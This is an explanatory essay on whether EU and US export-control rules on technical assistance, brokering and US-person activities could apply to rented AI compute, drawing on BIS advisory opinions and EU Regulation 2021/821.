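# Technical assistance, brokering and service controls as models for regulating rented AI compute

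## What do export controls cover, and why has rented compute escaped them?

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get a government's permission, called a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments use them to keep weapons, and the means of making weapons, away from particular countries and buyers. Many of the controls cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, including machine tools, telecommunications equipment and most computers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the dual-use controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The European Union has a single regulation, adopted in 2021, under which national authorities issue most licences.

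Since October 2022 BIS has applied these controls to the advanced chips that train and run large AI models, chiefly to limit what companies headquartered in China can obtain. A company that cannot buy the chips may still be able to rent them. Renting compute means paying by time or capacity to use AI chips that stay in the provider's data centre, and for years US export controls hardly applied to it. In November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) partly closed this gap by adding a licence requirement on the chips themselves. A government could also regulate the rental directly, as a service, following precedents in older law on repairs, technical advice and deal-making.

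### What a control can attach to

BIS tells exporters to establish five facts about a transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. For most purposes, these reduce to four things that can trigger a licence requirement: the item, its destination, its end use or end user, and a person's activity.

A company that makes computer-controlled milling machines accurate enough to cut missile parts checks a control list before selling one abroad. A control list is a published catalogue of sensitive items, described by their technical characteristics. The American one, the Commerce Control List, covers "items", which eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (1996), the government's online text, defines as commodities, software and technology. That definition omits services, which matters a good deal for cloud computing. The EU's list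 is Annex I to its 2021 regulation.

Whether the company needs a licence usually depends on the machine's destination as well as on whether the machine is on the list. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) explains that an item that falls under the EAR needs a licence only if another part of the rules requires one. In the EU, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, standing general authorisations cover exports to countries such as Japan and Canada on certain conditions. Authorities would look much more closely at an export of the same machine to a country under an arms embargo.

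Suppose the company also sells an older, less accurate model that is on no control list. It can ordinarily ship that model without a licence, but a catch-all control may apply if the buyer means to make missile parts with it. Catch-all controls require a licence because of the intended use or user, even when the item is unlisted. The American catch-alls listed by BIS include those for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons uses, and for naval nuclear propulsion. The European ones cover items intended, even in part, for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. They also cover parts for military goods that were exported from the EU without authorisation.

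Under a catch-all, a seller's duty to apply for a licence depends on somebody else's plans, so the law uses a knowledge standard. In the US rules, "knowledge" means actual knowledge that something is so or is substantially certain to happen, and also awareness of a high probability of it. BIS can infer that awareness from warning signs the seller ignored. For example, a toolmaker who notices that a supposed furniture factory has the same address as a rocket institute, and ships the lathe without asking why, would have trouble claiming not to have known.

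The remaining kind of control applies to what a person does. If the milling machine breaks down years after the sale, the manufacturer may send an engineer to repair it. She takes no listed items across a border, but her work may still keep a missile programme running. US law therefore requires a licence for some activities of US persons, broadly meaning US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. The version that BIS (2009) quoted in a letter to a cloud company applied to any "contract, service, or employment" that the person knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS added that the provision can apply even when the item involved is outside the EAR. EU law also controls technical assistance, meaning any technical service, including support, and brokering,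 meaning arranging deals between foreign countries.

### What the customer rents, and from whom

The most basic form of rented compute is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider supplies processing, storage and networking, and keeps the machines powered and cooled. The customer installs and runs its own software. A small customer may use a shared pool of machines for an afternoon, while a company training a large model is more likely to reserve a fixed block of chips for weeks or months.

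Providers also sell help with using the hardware, such as software that spreads a job across many chips, saves its progress and restarts it after a fault, or engineers on call when it runs badly. The most involved service is managed training, in which the provider's staff set up, run or tune the customer's training job. These services may use the same chips as a bare rental, but they differ in how much skilled human work goes into the customer's project and how much the provider learns about it. A provider of managed training is much more like the engineer with the milling machine than a provider of bare IaaS is.

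Several companies can stand between the chip factory and the person who uses the chips. The chip seller supplies the hardware. A data centre owner provides the building and the power, and sometimes owns the servers. A cloud operator runs the service and signs up customers. It may also sell capacity in bulk to a reseller, which rents it out under its own contracts. The customer may be a subsidiary of a company in another country. A large cloud company can fill most of these roles, but when they are split, the company with legal responsibility can easily be one that doesn't know who the customer is. For example, a reseller that has never handled a chip may take the customer's order, and the chip seller, which has to consider export licensing, may never learn the customer's name.

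Even an operator that deals directly with its customers has limited information about them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, sorts customer information by how easily providers can access it. It found that providers already hold a lot of information for billing and maintaining the service, and can see the locations, time zones, devices and internet addresses from which people log in. There is other information that, by design, they typically cannot retain or inspect. A provider will therefore often have a fair idea of who is paying and from where, but know much less about what the computation is for. Catch-all controls depend on that purpose, so they are poorly matched to the information providers have.

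*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that sellers of AI compute above a certain scale verify each customer's identity and beneficial owners, much as banks do, and report high-risk cases to the government. It did not propose new export controls to bar more companies from the cloud. Identity checks would help enforce a ban on serving a particular customer, but a separate rule would have to impose that ban.

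### Why a rental is not an export of the chip

Villasenor drew the relevant distinction in a report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Questions of jurisdiction usually turn on where data is, and questions of privacy on who has access to it, but export control, as Villasenor, in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* (2011), put it, "primarily addresses movement". A rental involves very little movement of anything on a control list. Consider a developer in China that rents American chips in Japan:

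1. The chip seller ships servers to the data centre in Japan. This is an export, and BIS can require a licence for it. The destination is Japan, and the company that takes delivery is Japanese.
2. The developer signs a contract with the cloud operator and receives a login. The servers stay in their racks.
3. The developer uploads its own code and training data, which travel towards the chips.
4. The chips do the computation, and the developer downloads the output, which may include a trained model.

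After the delivery to Japan, only data and results cross a border to the customer. The hardware and the software installed on it stay with the operator. The operator might send the customer technology in the export-control sense, such as an unpublished manual, but a competent customer may not need it. If the data centre is in the United States, there is not even an original export, because the chips never left the country.

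US rules require a licence to ship advanced chips for a company that is headquartered in China or has a parent headquartered there. A seller would therefore need a licence to deliver a rack of these chips to a Chinese-owned firm in Tokyo. Until November 2026, the firm could rent the same rack from a Japanese owner with no equivalent licence requirement.

In October 2023, in comments accompanying revised chip controls, BIS expressed concern that China could use IaaS to undermine them and said it was still considering a regulatory response. It responded in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) explains that BIS created a control-list entry for certain AI models, then presumed that certain IaaS services would result in an unauthorised export of such a model. The chips stayed where they were, but the trained model could count as an item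 leaving the data centre, which gave BIS an export to control.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and the rule of November 2026 formally removed the entry for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The National Law Review article concluded in 2025 that, with the Diffusion Rule gone, no US export control would restrict IaaS and the owners of lawfully obtained chips could use them for any purpose. That conclusion was too broad, because the control on weapons-related services by US persons still applied. BIS now takes a less permissive view of some past remote-access deployments, though Morrison Foerster describes the agency's statements about their legality as significant but contestable.

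### What BIS told cloud companies

Much of the accepted view rests on three short letters from BIS about cloud computing, dated 2009, 2011 and 2014 and listed on its *Advisory Opinions* page. BIS writes such letters when companies ask how the EAR apply to their business, and it publishes some of them with the names removed.

The January 2009 letter is by far the most important. An unnamed company had asked BIS five questions about selling computing capacity over the internet, either through a "grid" of loosely linked computers or through a cloud. The company said that customers needed no special expertise, that the software they had to download was generally open source, and that it could not see what applications they ran.

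The company wanted to know, to begin with, whether the service fell under the EAR at all if no controlled software or technology changed hands. BIS answered that it did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The answer came with exceptions. Sending the customer software that is subject to the EAR would be an export. Unpublished manuals, instruction or consulting that taught the customer how to use the capacity would also come under the rules as technology. A provider of bare IaaS can avoid most of this, but a provider of managed training, whose staff spend weeks advising the customer, would have to think harder about it. (Coming under the EAR, again, does not by itself mean needing a licence.)

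In the same letter, BIS placed cloud computing outside the controls on items but found it subject to the control on the activities of US persons, a point that later summaries tend to leave out. BIS accepted the company's description of computing capacity as a service, so the restriction on services applied. A US provider would need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist the missile, chemical or biological weapons work described in the rule.

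BIS also considered who exports the results of the computation. Its rules define an exporter as a person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of items abroad, and that authority belongs to a party who gets the primary benefit of the transaction. The customer benefits from taking its results home, so the provider is generally not the exporter. But BIS wrote that a foreign customer cannot be the exporter either, because it is not in the United States. Unless the provider is acting as the customer's agent, no one appears to be the exporter of the results. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) considered a different case, in which an American customer puts controlled data in the cloud, and concluded that the customer would bear the burden of compliance.

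BIS also considered how an existing limit on remote use applied to cloud providers. License Exception APP is a standing permission to export certain powerful computers without an individual licence. One of its conditions barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, in person or "computationally". BIS decided that this condition still bound cloud providers in principle, but did not apply where a customer's work might run on many machines at once and nobody could tell which. That reasoning suits a shared pool in 2009 much better than it suits a customer who has reserved an identified block of AI chips for three months.

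BIS told the company that it did not have to ask about customers' nationality, though it should take a user's location into account if it knew of certain missile work. BIS also reminded it that the Treasury Department's sanctions office might require a licence for services to some places and people, regardless of the EAR.

The January 2011 opinion concerned a provider's own staff. Under US rules, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The provider asked whether this would apply if its foreign network administrators might see customers' data. BIS reasoned that the provider could not be making a deemed export because it was not an exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that this gets the concept backwards, since the deemed export rule is meant to cover people who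 have not exported anything in the ordinary sense. Nixon Peabody found the conclusion odd for the same reason. The criticism looks right, but neither the opinion nor its flaws do much to settle whether a provider may rent chips to a company abroad.

In November 2014, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* considered online stores in which customers use an application on the seller's server without downloading it, and whether foreign government users would need a licence for certain encryption software offered that way. Following the 2009 letter, it concluded that no software is exported when a foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back, although technology may be. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this view literalist, because the user can do everything with the program that he could have done with a copy on his own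 hard drive. That is hard to dispute as a description of what the customer gets, but BIS was applying a rule about transfers, and the program had not been transferred.

The letters leave several questions open. BIS limited the 2009 opinion to the facts it was given, including that the provider could not see what its customers were running, and warned that different facts might bring different obligations. It did not explain how close the link between a computation and a weapon must be before the service "directly" assists, or what signs should put a provider on notice when it cannot inspect the work. The weapons clauses it quoted did not clearly cover a model trained for conventional military use. The 2014 opinion did not mention weapons uses. None of the three companies had asked about a provider whose engineers run the customer's training job and know its purpose.

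The 2009 letter established that selling compute is a service, and that a control on services can apply to it even when no item is exported. The United States and the European Union both have such controls, and sanctions law includes more of them. Could these laws, which already cover services and the people who perform them, fill the gap left by controls on chips?

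## How does the European Union control technical assistance and brokering?

The EU regulates technical assistance (Article 8) and brokering (Article 6) in the same law that controls exports of dual-use goods, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2021). It has applied since 9 September 2021 and directly binds people and companies in every member state. In general, a person needs an authorisation (a licence) only when the service concerns an item on the EU control list and the authorities have warned that the item may be going to a weapons programme or another forbidden use. A person who learns of such a use independently must report it.

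### What counts as technical assistance?

Suppose a company outside the EU is building a stand for test-firing rocket engines. The stand shakes badly, and the company asks an engineer in Munich for help. Article 2(9) of the Regulation defines technical assistance as technical support for repairing, developing, making, assembling, testing or maintaining something, "or any other technical service". This includes instruction, advice, training and consulting, whether given in person, by telephone or online. The engineer therefore provides technical assistance whether she tightens the bolts herself or studies the vibration data and recommends a stiffer frame. The definition is very broad because the Regulation never defines a "technical service", and almost all the limits on the control come from other provisions.

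Some of what she does may also be an export. Under Article 2(2), sending software or technology out of the EU electronically is an export, and so is describing technology over the telephone. If she emails the customer a drawing of a better frame, the ordinary export rules apply to it. The control on assistance matters most for help that is never put into a file or a specification, such as a demonstration or a week of hands-on repair.

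Under Article 2(10), anyone who provides assistance from the EU into another country is a provider. This covers the engineer if she advises the foreign company from her desk in Munich, and a Canadian consultant who does the same from a Munich hotel room. If the engineer flies out to the site, she is still a provider because she lives in a member state. A company established in a member state is also a provider when it assists at the site. Citizenship is irrelevant, so a German engineer who has emigrated and joined a firm near the test site falls outside the definition. The wording also excludes an EU company's separately incorporated subsidiary there.

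The customer could instead send a technician to Munich for two weeks of training. *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation* (2021), by Bromley and Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that no EU legislation covered this kind of training until 2021. Several member states had their own rules, some using export licences and others visa screening. The Regulation now covers a provider living or established in the EU who assists a resident of a non-EU country "temporarily present" in the EU. That wording excludes help given to a foreign graduate who has settled permanently in Munich.

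### When does the engineer need an authorisation?

Article 8 applies to assistance "related to" items in Annex I, the EU's control list. If the test stand is on that list, Article 8 can apply even if the engineer didn't sell the stand and it didn't come from the EU. But the Regulation gives no test for how closely the assistance must relate to the item. Advice on the stand's frame plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether advice on the control room's air conditioning does.

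If the stand is too crude to be on the list, Article 8 does not apply unless a member state has extended it. This makes the control on assistance narrower than the control on goods. Article 4, the EU's catch-all, covers unlisted dual-use items, so a dealer may need an authorisation to ship simple pressure gauges to a missile plant if the authorities have warned the dealer. Under the Regulation alone, an engineer who visits the plant to show the staff how to fit the gauges does not need one. The official summary on EUR-Lex groups unlisted items with "any associated brokering services or technical assistance", as if all of them needed authorisation on the same terms.

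Article 4(1) lists the forbidden uses. They include work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, from development to storage and detection. They also include the development, production, maintenance or storage of missiles that can deliver such weapons. Test-firing an engine for one of these missiles would ordinarily count as development.

Article 4(1) also covers military end use, but only if the purchasing country or the destination is under an arms embargo. The embargo can come from the EU, from a binding resolution of the UN Security Council, or from the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Military end use has a fairly narrow meaning here:

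- building the items into military equipment;
- using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain military equipment;
- using unfinished products in a plant that makes military equipment.

An army's use of a listed stand to test artillery rockets is a military end use in this sense, but its use of a listed computer to run payroll is not. The last use in Article 4(1), as parts for illegally exported military goods, would rarely concern an engineer, though it might if she were asked to fit a listed component to an illegally exported military helicopter.

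Under Article 8, the purpose of the items matters more than the purpose of the engineer's own work. The items need only be for a forbidden use "in part". If the customer tests satellite launchers on the stand one week and missiles the next, her advice can be controlled even if she only ever worked on the launchers. But if the stand really is civilian, and the customer's staff later apply what they learned from her to unlisted equipment at a missile site, Article 8 does not clearly cover her advice.

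### Told by an authority, or aware already

If the German licensing office writes to tell the engineer that the stand is, or may be, for a missile, she needs an authorisation to continue. A forbidden use does not by itself oblige her to do anything. The office can act on a possibility, and it may have intelligence that she could not have found herself.

Suppose no letter comes, but the customer's specification mentions the weight of a warhead. The engineer is now aware of the forbidden use, so Article 8(2) obliges her to notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation. The article sets no deadline for that decision and does not expressly require her to stop work while she waits. Her duty to notify applies only if she is aware that the items *are* for a forbidden use, whereas the authority can require an authorisation if they *may* be.

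Often she will have much weaker evidence. For example, the customer might refuse to say which engines it is testing and pay through a trading company in another country. Suspicion of this kind creates no duty under the EU-wide rule, but Article 8(5) allows a member state to require an authorisation when the provider has "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use.

Much therefore depends on the word "aware", which the Regulation does not define. The American definition of knowledge can cover someone who ignores warning signs. EU legislators came closer to that idea in Article 5, on surveillance tools, where the duty to notify depends on what exporters learn from their "due diligence findings", but they left that phrase out of Article 8. According to the preamble, providers of technical assistance should screen their transactions for risk, but a preamble helps to interpret a law and does not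 create duties. An engineer who avoids asking questions seems to run less legal risk under Article 8 than under the American definition.

### Which help is exempt?

Article 8(3) lists six exceptions. The simplest covers technical assistance provided in or into the countries listed as destinations in one of the EU's standing general authorisations. EUR-Lex names ten, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, Norway and Switzerland. The exception also covers assistance given "towards a resident" of one of these countries, so advising a Japanese company about a project elsewhere could be exempt too.

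Another exception covers passing on information that is in the public domain or is basic scientific research. The engineer can teach a foreign visitor from a published textbook on vibration, but if she applies the textbook's methods to the customer's own measurements, she is probably doing more than transferring public information. The boundary has long been uncertain. The Council of the European Union's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means* (2005), a note agreed by officials from the member states, recorded that national readings of the public domain exemption for technology could differ. It suggested only that posting product details on a freely available website was "arguably" not a transfer of technology. In 2021 Bromley and Brockmann still listed "public domain" and "basic scientific research" among the terms that member states interpret differently,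 and wrote that the new Regulation called for guidance without settling their meaning. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), on compliance programmes for research involving dual-use items, soon gave universities and laboratories some guidance.

The exception with the most practical importance for manufacturers covers the minimum help necessary to install, operate, check or repair an item that already has an export authorisation. If the engineer's employer sold the test stand under a licence, she can go out to install it and show the customer how to run it. The Council of the European Union explained a very similar phrase in the rules on technology by comparing it to the manual that comes with a television or a washing machine. In its view, technology may go beyond the minimum if:

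- the exporter is not sending any equipment;
- the technology supports equipment that someone else supplied;
- the customer has bought components but needs the technology for a complete system;
- the equipment has had an upgrade since the original sale.

By the same reasoning, fixing the stand would be exempt, but redesigning it to hold a much larger engine would not.

The remaining exceptions cover member states' agencies carrying out official tasks, assistance for a member state's armed forces, and certain purposes that the EU exempts in its rules on missile technology.

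### How does the brokering control work?

Suppose an agent in Antwerp arranges the sale of a precision machine tool from a warehouse in Singapore to a factory in Pakistan. She introduces the parties and negotiates the price for a commission. The tool never enters the EU, so no EU country can stop it as an export. The brokering control lets the Belgian authorities regulate the agent instead.

Under Article 2(7), brokering includes negotiating or arranging the purchase, sale or supply of dual-use items from one country outside the EU to another, as the agent in Antwerp does. It also includes buying or selling such items when they are located outside the EU so that they can go to a different country outside it. A dealer who buys the tool in Singapore with his own money and resells it to Pakistan is therefore a broker too, even though he acts for nobody else.

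In both cases the item must be going from one third country (a country outside the EU) to another. If the tool starts in Antwerp, the sale is an export and the export rules apply. The sale is also not brokering if the tool goes from Singapore to a buyer in France, or if it is sold in Singapore and stays there.

The definition also excludes anyone who provides only ancillary services, which are transport, finance, insurance or reinsurance, and general advertising. The shipping line that carries the tool to Karachi is not a broker, and neither is the bank that lends the buyer the money. But the exclusion applies only to the "sole provision" of such services, so if the shipping line also found the buyer and negotiated the sale, it would be a broker.

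The rest of Article 6 closely follows the rules on assistance. The tool must be listed in Annex I. If the Belgian authorities inform the agent that the tool is or may be for one of the uses in Article 4(1), she needs an authorisation. If she becomes aware of such a use herself, she has to notify them. A member state may extend the control to unlisted items, or to a broker who has grounds to suspect such a use. Article 6 lists no exceptions, so brokering has no equivalent of the friendly-country exemption for technical assistance.

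The rules on who can be a broker also differ a little. A broker is anyone who provides the service from EU territory into a third country, including a foreign dealer working from a hotel in Antwerp. The definition does not mention brokers who live in the EU and work elsewhere. The Antwerp agent would seem to fall outside Article 6 if she flew to Dubai and arranged the whole sale there, whereas an engineer who lives in the EU still counts as a provider of technical assistance when she gives it anywhere outside the EU.

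### Why brokering came into the Regulation twelve years before assistance

The EU's rules on technical assistance are older than its rules on brokering. The Council of the European Union's *Council Joint Action of 22 June 2000* (2000) defined technical assistance in almost the same words as the present Regulation, but did not mention advice or electronic means. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Joint Action on the same day as an earlier dual-use regulation. The Joint Action required controls on assistance for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that deliver them. It also asked member states to consider similar controls on assistance for other military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

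The EU needed two laws because its powers were limited at the time. The dual-use regulations rest on its power over trade, and they excluded services and transfers of technology that involved people crossing a border. The joint action was an agreement between governments on foreign and security policy. Michel, Caponetti and colleagues (2020), in *The European Union Dual-Use Items Control Regime*, explain that each member state had to write it into national law, whereas a regulation applies directly. As a result, an engineer who emailed a controlled drawing from Munich was exporting technology under the regulation. If she flew out and explained the same drawing in the customer's office, she came under whatever law her own country had passed to carry out the joint action.

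The EU's brokering control goes back to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which binds all states and responded to the risk that terrorists and traffickers would obtain weapons of mass destruction. The resolution requires states to prevent "illicit trafficking and brokering" in such weapons and related materials, but does not define brokering or require states to license it. It defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology that could be used for these weapons and are on national control lists or covered by the relevant treaties. The preamble to the EU's 2009 regulation repeats that definition, which probably helps explain why the brokering control applies to listed items.

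The resolution also requires controls on services connected with exports, such as financing and transport. The EU's definition of brokering excludes financing and transport, so member states have to control them through other laws.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) introduced the EU-wide brokering control. Article 7 excluded services that involved people crossing borders, so the regulation still did not cover technical assistance given in person. Brokering could be controlled despite this exclusion because an agent can arrange a sale without travelling. The brokering control was narrower than it is now, covering listed items for weapons of mass destruction and their missiles. Member states could add unlisted items or military uses in countries under an embargo.

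The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) explained that the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009, had made technical assistance involving movement across a border an EU responsibility. The preamble to the 2021 Regulation makes the same point and adds that controls on such assistance should be harmonised.

| Law | Activity | Must it concern a listed item? | Forbidden uses | Whose activity, and where |
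|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Action, 2000 | Technical assistance | Only if the help is oral | Weapons of mass destruction and their missiles; states to consider military uses under an embargo | Providers established in the EU, helping outside it |
| Regulation, 2009 | Brokering | Yes, unless a state extends it | Weapons of mass destruction and their missiles; states may add military uses under an embargo | Brokers resident or established in the EU, working from it |
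| Regulation, 2021 | Brokering | Yes, unless a state extends it | All uses in Article 4(1) | Anyone working from the EU |
| Regulation, 2021 | Technical assistance | Yes, unless a state extends it | All uses in Article 4(1) | Anyone working from the EU; EU residents and companies helping abroad or helping foreign visitors |

For technical assistance, the 2021 Regulation extended the EU-wide control in most respects. It applies directly, covers foreign visitors, and includes military uses in embargoed countries, which the Council had only asked member states to consider controlling. But it is narrower in one respect, because Article 8 covers only assistance related to listed items. The joint action depended on the purpose of the assistance, and except for oral help it did not matter whether a listed item was involved. An engineer who repairs unlisted equipment at a nuclear weapons plant is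 therefore outside the current EU-wide rule. National laws passed under the joint action may still cover her, since the 2021 Regulation repealed its 2009 predecessor without mentioning the joint action. The Regulation does not explain how the two now relate.

The brokering control also expanded in 2021, partly because the article on brokering refers to Article 4(1). In 2009, Article 4(1) covered only weapons of mass destruction and their missiles, and separate paragraphs covered the other forbidden uses. In 2021, the legislators moved all of these uses into Article 4(1). The European Commission had proposed a broader brokering control that would have applied to unlisted items throughout the EU, added terrorism and human rights violations to the forbidden uses, and treated EU companies' foreign subsidiaries as brokers, but none of these changes became an EU-wide rule.

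### What an authorisation contains, and what member states add

The procedure suits transactions that involve a particular object in a particular place. Under Article 13, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* (2016), authorisations for brokering and for technical assistance must both identify the end user and its exact location. A brokering authorisation must also cover a set quantity of specific items and identify where they are. Applicants for either must describe the items, their quantity and location, and the other parties involved.

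Providers apply to the authority of the country where they are resident or established, so the engineer would apply in Germany and the agent in Belgium. A visiting foreigner applies in the member state from which he provides the service. National authorities must consider any sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended use, and the risk that the items will be diverted to someone else. Brokers and providers of assistance must keep records for at least five years, and authorities must have the powers to check compliance, which can include entering business premises.

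Each member state sets its own penalties. Bromley and Brockmann report that maximum prison sentences for breaking dual-use export controls range from three years in Slovakia to 30 in France.

Member states can also widen the control. A state that used both options in Article 8 could require an authorisation for assistance with unlisted items on the basis of suspicion alone. The engineer helping with a home-made test stand for a secretive customer would then need permission in that state but perhaps not in its neighbour. States must notify the European Commission of these additions, and the Commission publishes them. The exceptions in Article 8(3) apply to the EU-wide duties, so it is less clear that a national rule based on suspicion has to include them.

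Germany restricts services more widely than Article 8 alone would. *Restrictions on the movement of services (technical assistance)*, from German customs (Zoll), defines technical assistance much as the EU does. It includes development, production, repair, training and any other technical support, whether oral, written or electronic. A provider may need an authorisation, or the assistance may be prohibited. Some providers must notify the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, which then decides whether they need an authorisation. The restrictions can depend on the country or individual receiving the help as well as on the goods. Some of them come from embargoes rather than export control law, and Zoll does not separate the two. Its guidance is therefore better evidence that German providers have to look beyond Annex I than of how far Germany has used the options in Article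 8.

The EU-wide rules could still change. The Commission has to evaluate the Regulation between September 2026 and September 2028. In the meantime, it can update the list in Annex I, in line with commitments made in international export control groups, unless Parliament or the Council objects. Adding an item to the list would automatically extend the controls on brokering and technical assistance to that item. Applying those controls to services that involve no listed item would take new legislation.

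## How does the United States control support given by its own people and companies?

US law already controls some services that involve no listed item. Section 744.6 of the EAR forbids US persons to "support" certain weapons programmes and military intelligence bodies without a licence. An American engineer could therefore need a licence from BIS to steady the shaking test stand, even if the stand were too crude for any control list and contained nothing made in the United States. In 2009, BIS told a cloud company that it might need a licence under the same section to sell computing capacity.

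BIS has used section 744.6 much more since then. In October 2022 it used the section to restrict American help for advanced chip factories in China, and in May 2025 it warned that the section could cover help with training AI models. Both times BIS tied the activity to weapons or military intelligence, because Congress has authorised controls on what US persons do only for a short list of purposes.

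### Who is a US person?

The term "US person" covers American companies, anyone in the United States, and US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. An American engineer who moved to Dubai twenty years ago and works for a local firm is therefore still a US person, whereas a German colleague in the same position would be outside the EU's control on technical assistance.

Whether a company is a US person depends on where it is incorporated. If an American cloud company sets up a subsidiary under Singapore law, the subsidiary is not a US person, but its parent and its American engineers and managers are. The subsidiary might therefore be free to take on a project that its parent and American staff could not work on without a licence.

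Section 744.6 does not apply if the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Treasury already prohibits the activity or requires a licence for it. The US person then deals with that department instead of BIS.

### What counts as support?

eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, which gives the section as it stood in August 2026, defines support as any of four things:

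1. sending an item that is not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, knowing that a listed end use or end user will receive the benefit of it;
2. transferring such an item within a foreign country, with the same knowledge;
3. facilitating either kind of movement;
4. performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" a listed end use or end user.

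The US provisions on moving items serve roughly the same purpose as the EU's brokering control, but they are broader. They apply to unlisted items, and the American examples of support include storing, freight forwarding, financing and transporting. The EU leaves the last two out of brokering.

The fourth kind of support is broad enough to cover employment as well as contracts, so an American could need a licence to take a job at a missile plant. In 2024, BIS proposed excluding purely administrative services, such as clerical work and translation, which suggests that the current wording can cover them.

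This wording is also wider than the wording the cloud company received in 2009. The restriction then covered services that the person knew would "directly" assist the weapons work. It now covers services that the person knows may assist or benefit that work. *Don't Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons*, a client note from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, dates the expansion to March 2021. A cloud provider therefore has less room to argue that computing time is too remote from the weapon, although the restriction still applies only if the provider knows about the weapon, in the EAR's broad sense of knowledge.

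### Which weapons and which users?

The list of end uses is short, and each has its own geography.

| What a US person may not support without a licence | Where the restriction applies |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | In or by any country not on a list of exempt countries |
| Missiles | In or by countries that raise missile technology concerns (group D:4) or are under a unilateral US embargo (group E:2) |
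| Chemical or biological weapons | Anywhere |
| Whole plants for making certain chemical weapons precursors | In or by countries outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on chemical and biological items |
| Military-intelligence end uses and end users | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and countries in groups E:1 (supporters of terrorism) or E:2 |

For the weapons, the restriction covers everything from design and production to operation and repair. BIS's proposed rule *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) describes the missile category as including space launch vehicles, sounding rockets and reconnaissance drones. The engineer in Munich could point out that she had worked only on satellite launchers, but in some countries this would not help an American engineer.

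BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added military intelligence to the section. The end users in this category are intelligence and reconnaissance organisations in a country's armed services or national guard, which excludes infantry divisions and civilian spy agencies.

BIS will probably refuse a licence application. It must do so if the support would contribute materially to one of the listed weapons, and it applies a presumption of denial if the support is for military intelligence.

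BIS can also tell a US person that she needs a licence because her activity "could involve" support for a listed end use. If it does so orally, it must send a written notice within two working days. This resembles the letter from the German licensing office. But an American who learns on her own that her work would support a missile needs a licence even if BIS has not contacted her, whereas the engineer in Munich would only have to notify the authority.

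### Why no American item need be involved

BIS first restricted what US persons do, rather than what they export, in 1991 under the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. The restrictions covered transport from the start, and BIS still declines to exempt ordinary shipping companies from the weapons restrictions. A 1994 executive order directed BIS to keep regulating US persons' activities that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. BIS explained in 2024 that the restriction applies even when the assistance involves no items subject to the EAR and no foreign company under specific US restrictions.

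US jurisdiction under section 744.6 depends on who provides the support. An American company that knew of a listed end use would therefore be covered whether the chips it rented out were Chinese-made or American.

### Which purposes did Congress authorise?

Section 744.6 now gets its legal authority from ECRA, the 2018 export control statute. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* (50 USC 4812) lets the President control the export, re-export and transfer of items under US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. Paragraph (a)(2) also lets the President control what US persons do, wherever they are, "relating to specific" things on a short list. Most of the list matches the weapons and precursor plants in the table above, but it also includes foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military, security, or intelligence services.

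When BIS described the statute in its 2021 rule, the last entry covered only "foreign military intelligence services". In December 2022 Congress changed the phrase to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", so the statute now covers foreign armies, internal security forces and civilian spy agencies. BIS has not used all of this authority. In August 2026 section 744.6 still covered only military intelligence and did not mention maritime nuclear projects.

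The list leaves out commercial activity, even when it is strategically important. It does not cover a private company that trains a general-purpose chatbot, because that work involves neither a weapon nor a foreign government service. The list also omits advanced computing, AI, economic competition and human rights abuses by private firms. Congress limited this power to US persons, so BIS could not use it to regulate a Japanese cloud operator if no Americans were involved in the deal. By contrast, BIS's power over items extends to foreigners and has no comparable list of subjects.

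How much the list excludes depends partly on how "relating to" is interpreted. BIS interpreted the phrase fairly broadly in 2024, when it proposed to control help for private companies that make equipment for foreign armies. That seems reasonable, since a factory filling an army's order is obviously related to the army. It would be much harder to justify including every company whose products an army might one day buy, because the word "specific" would then have hardly any effect.

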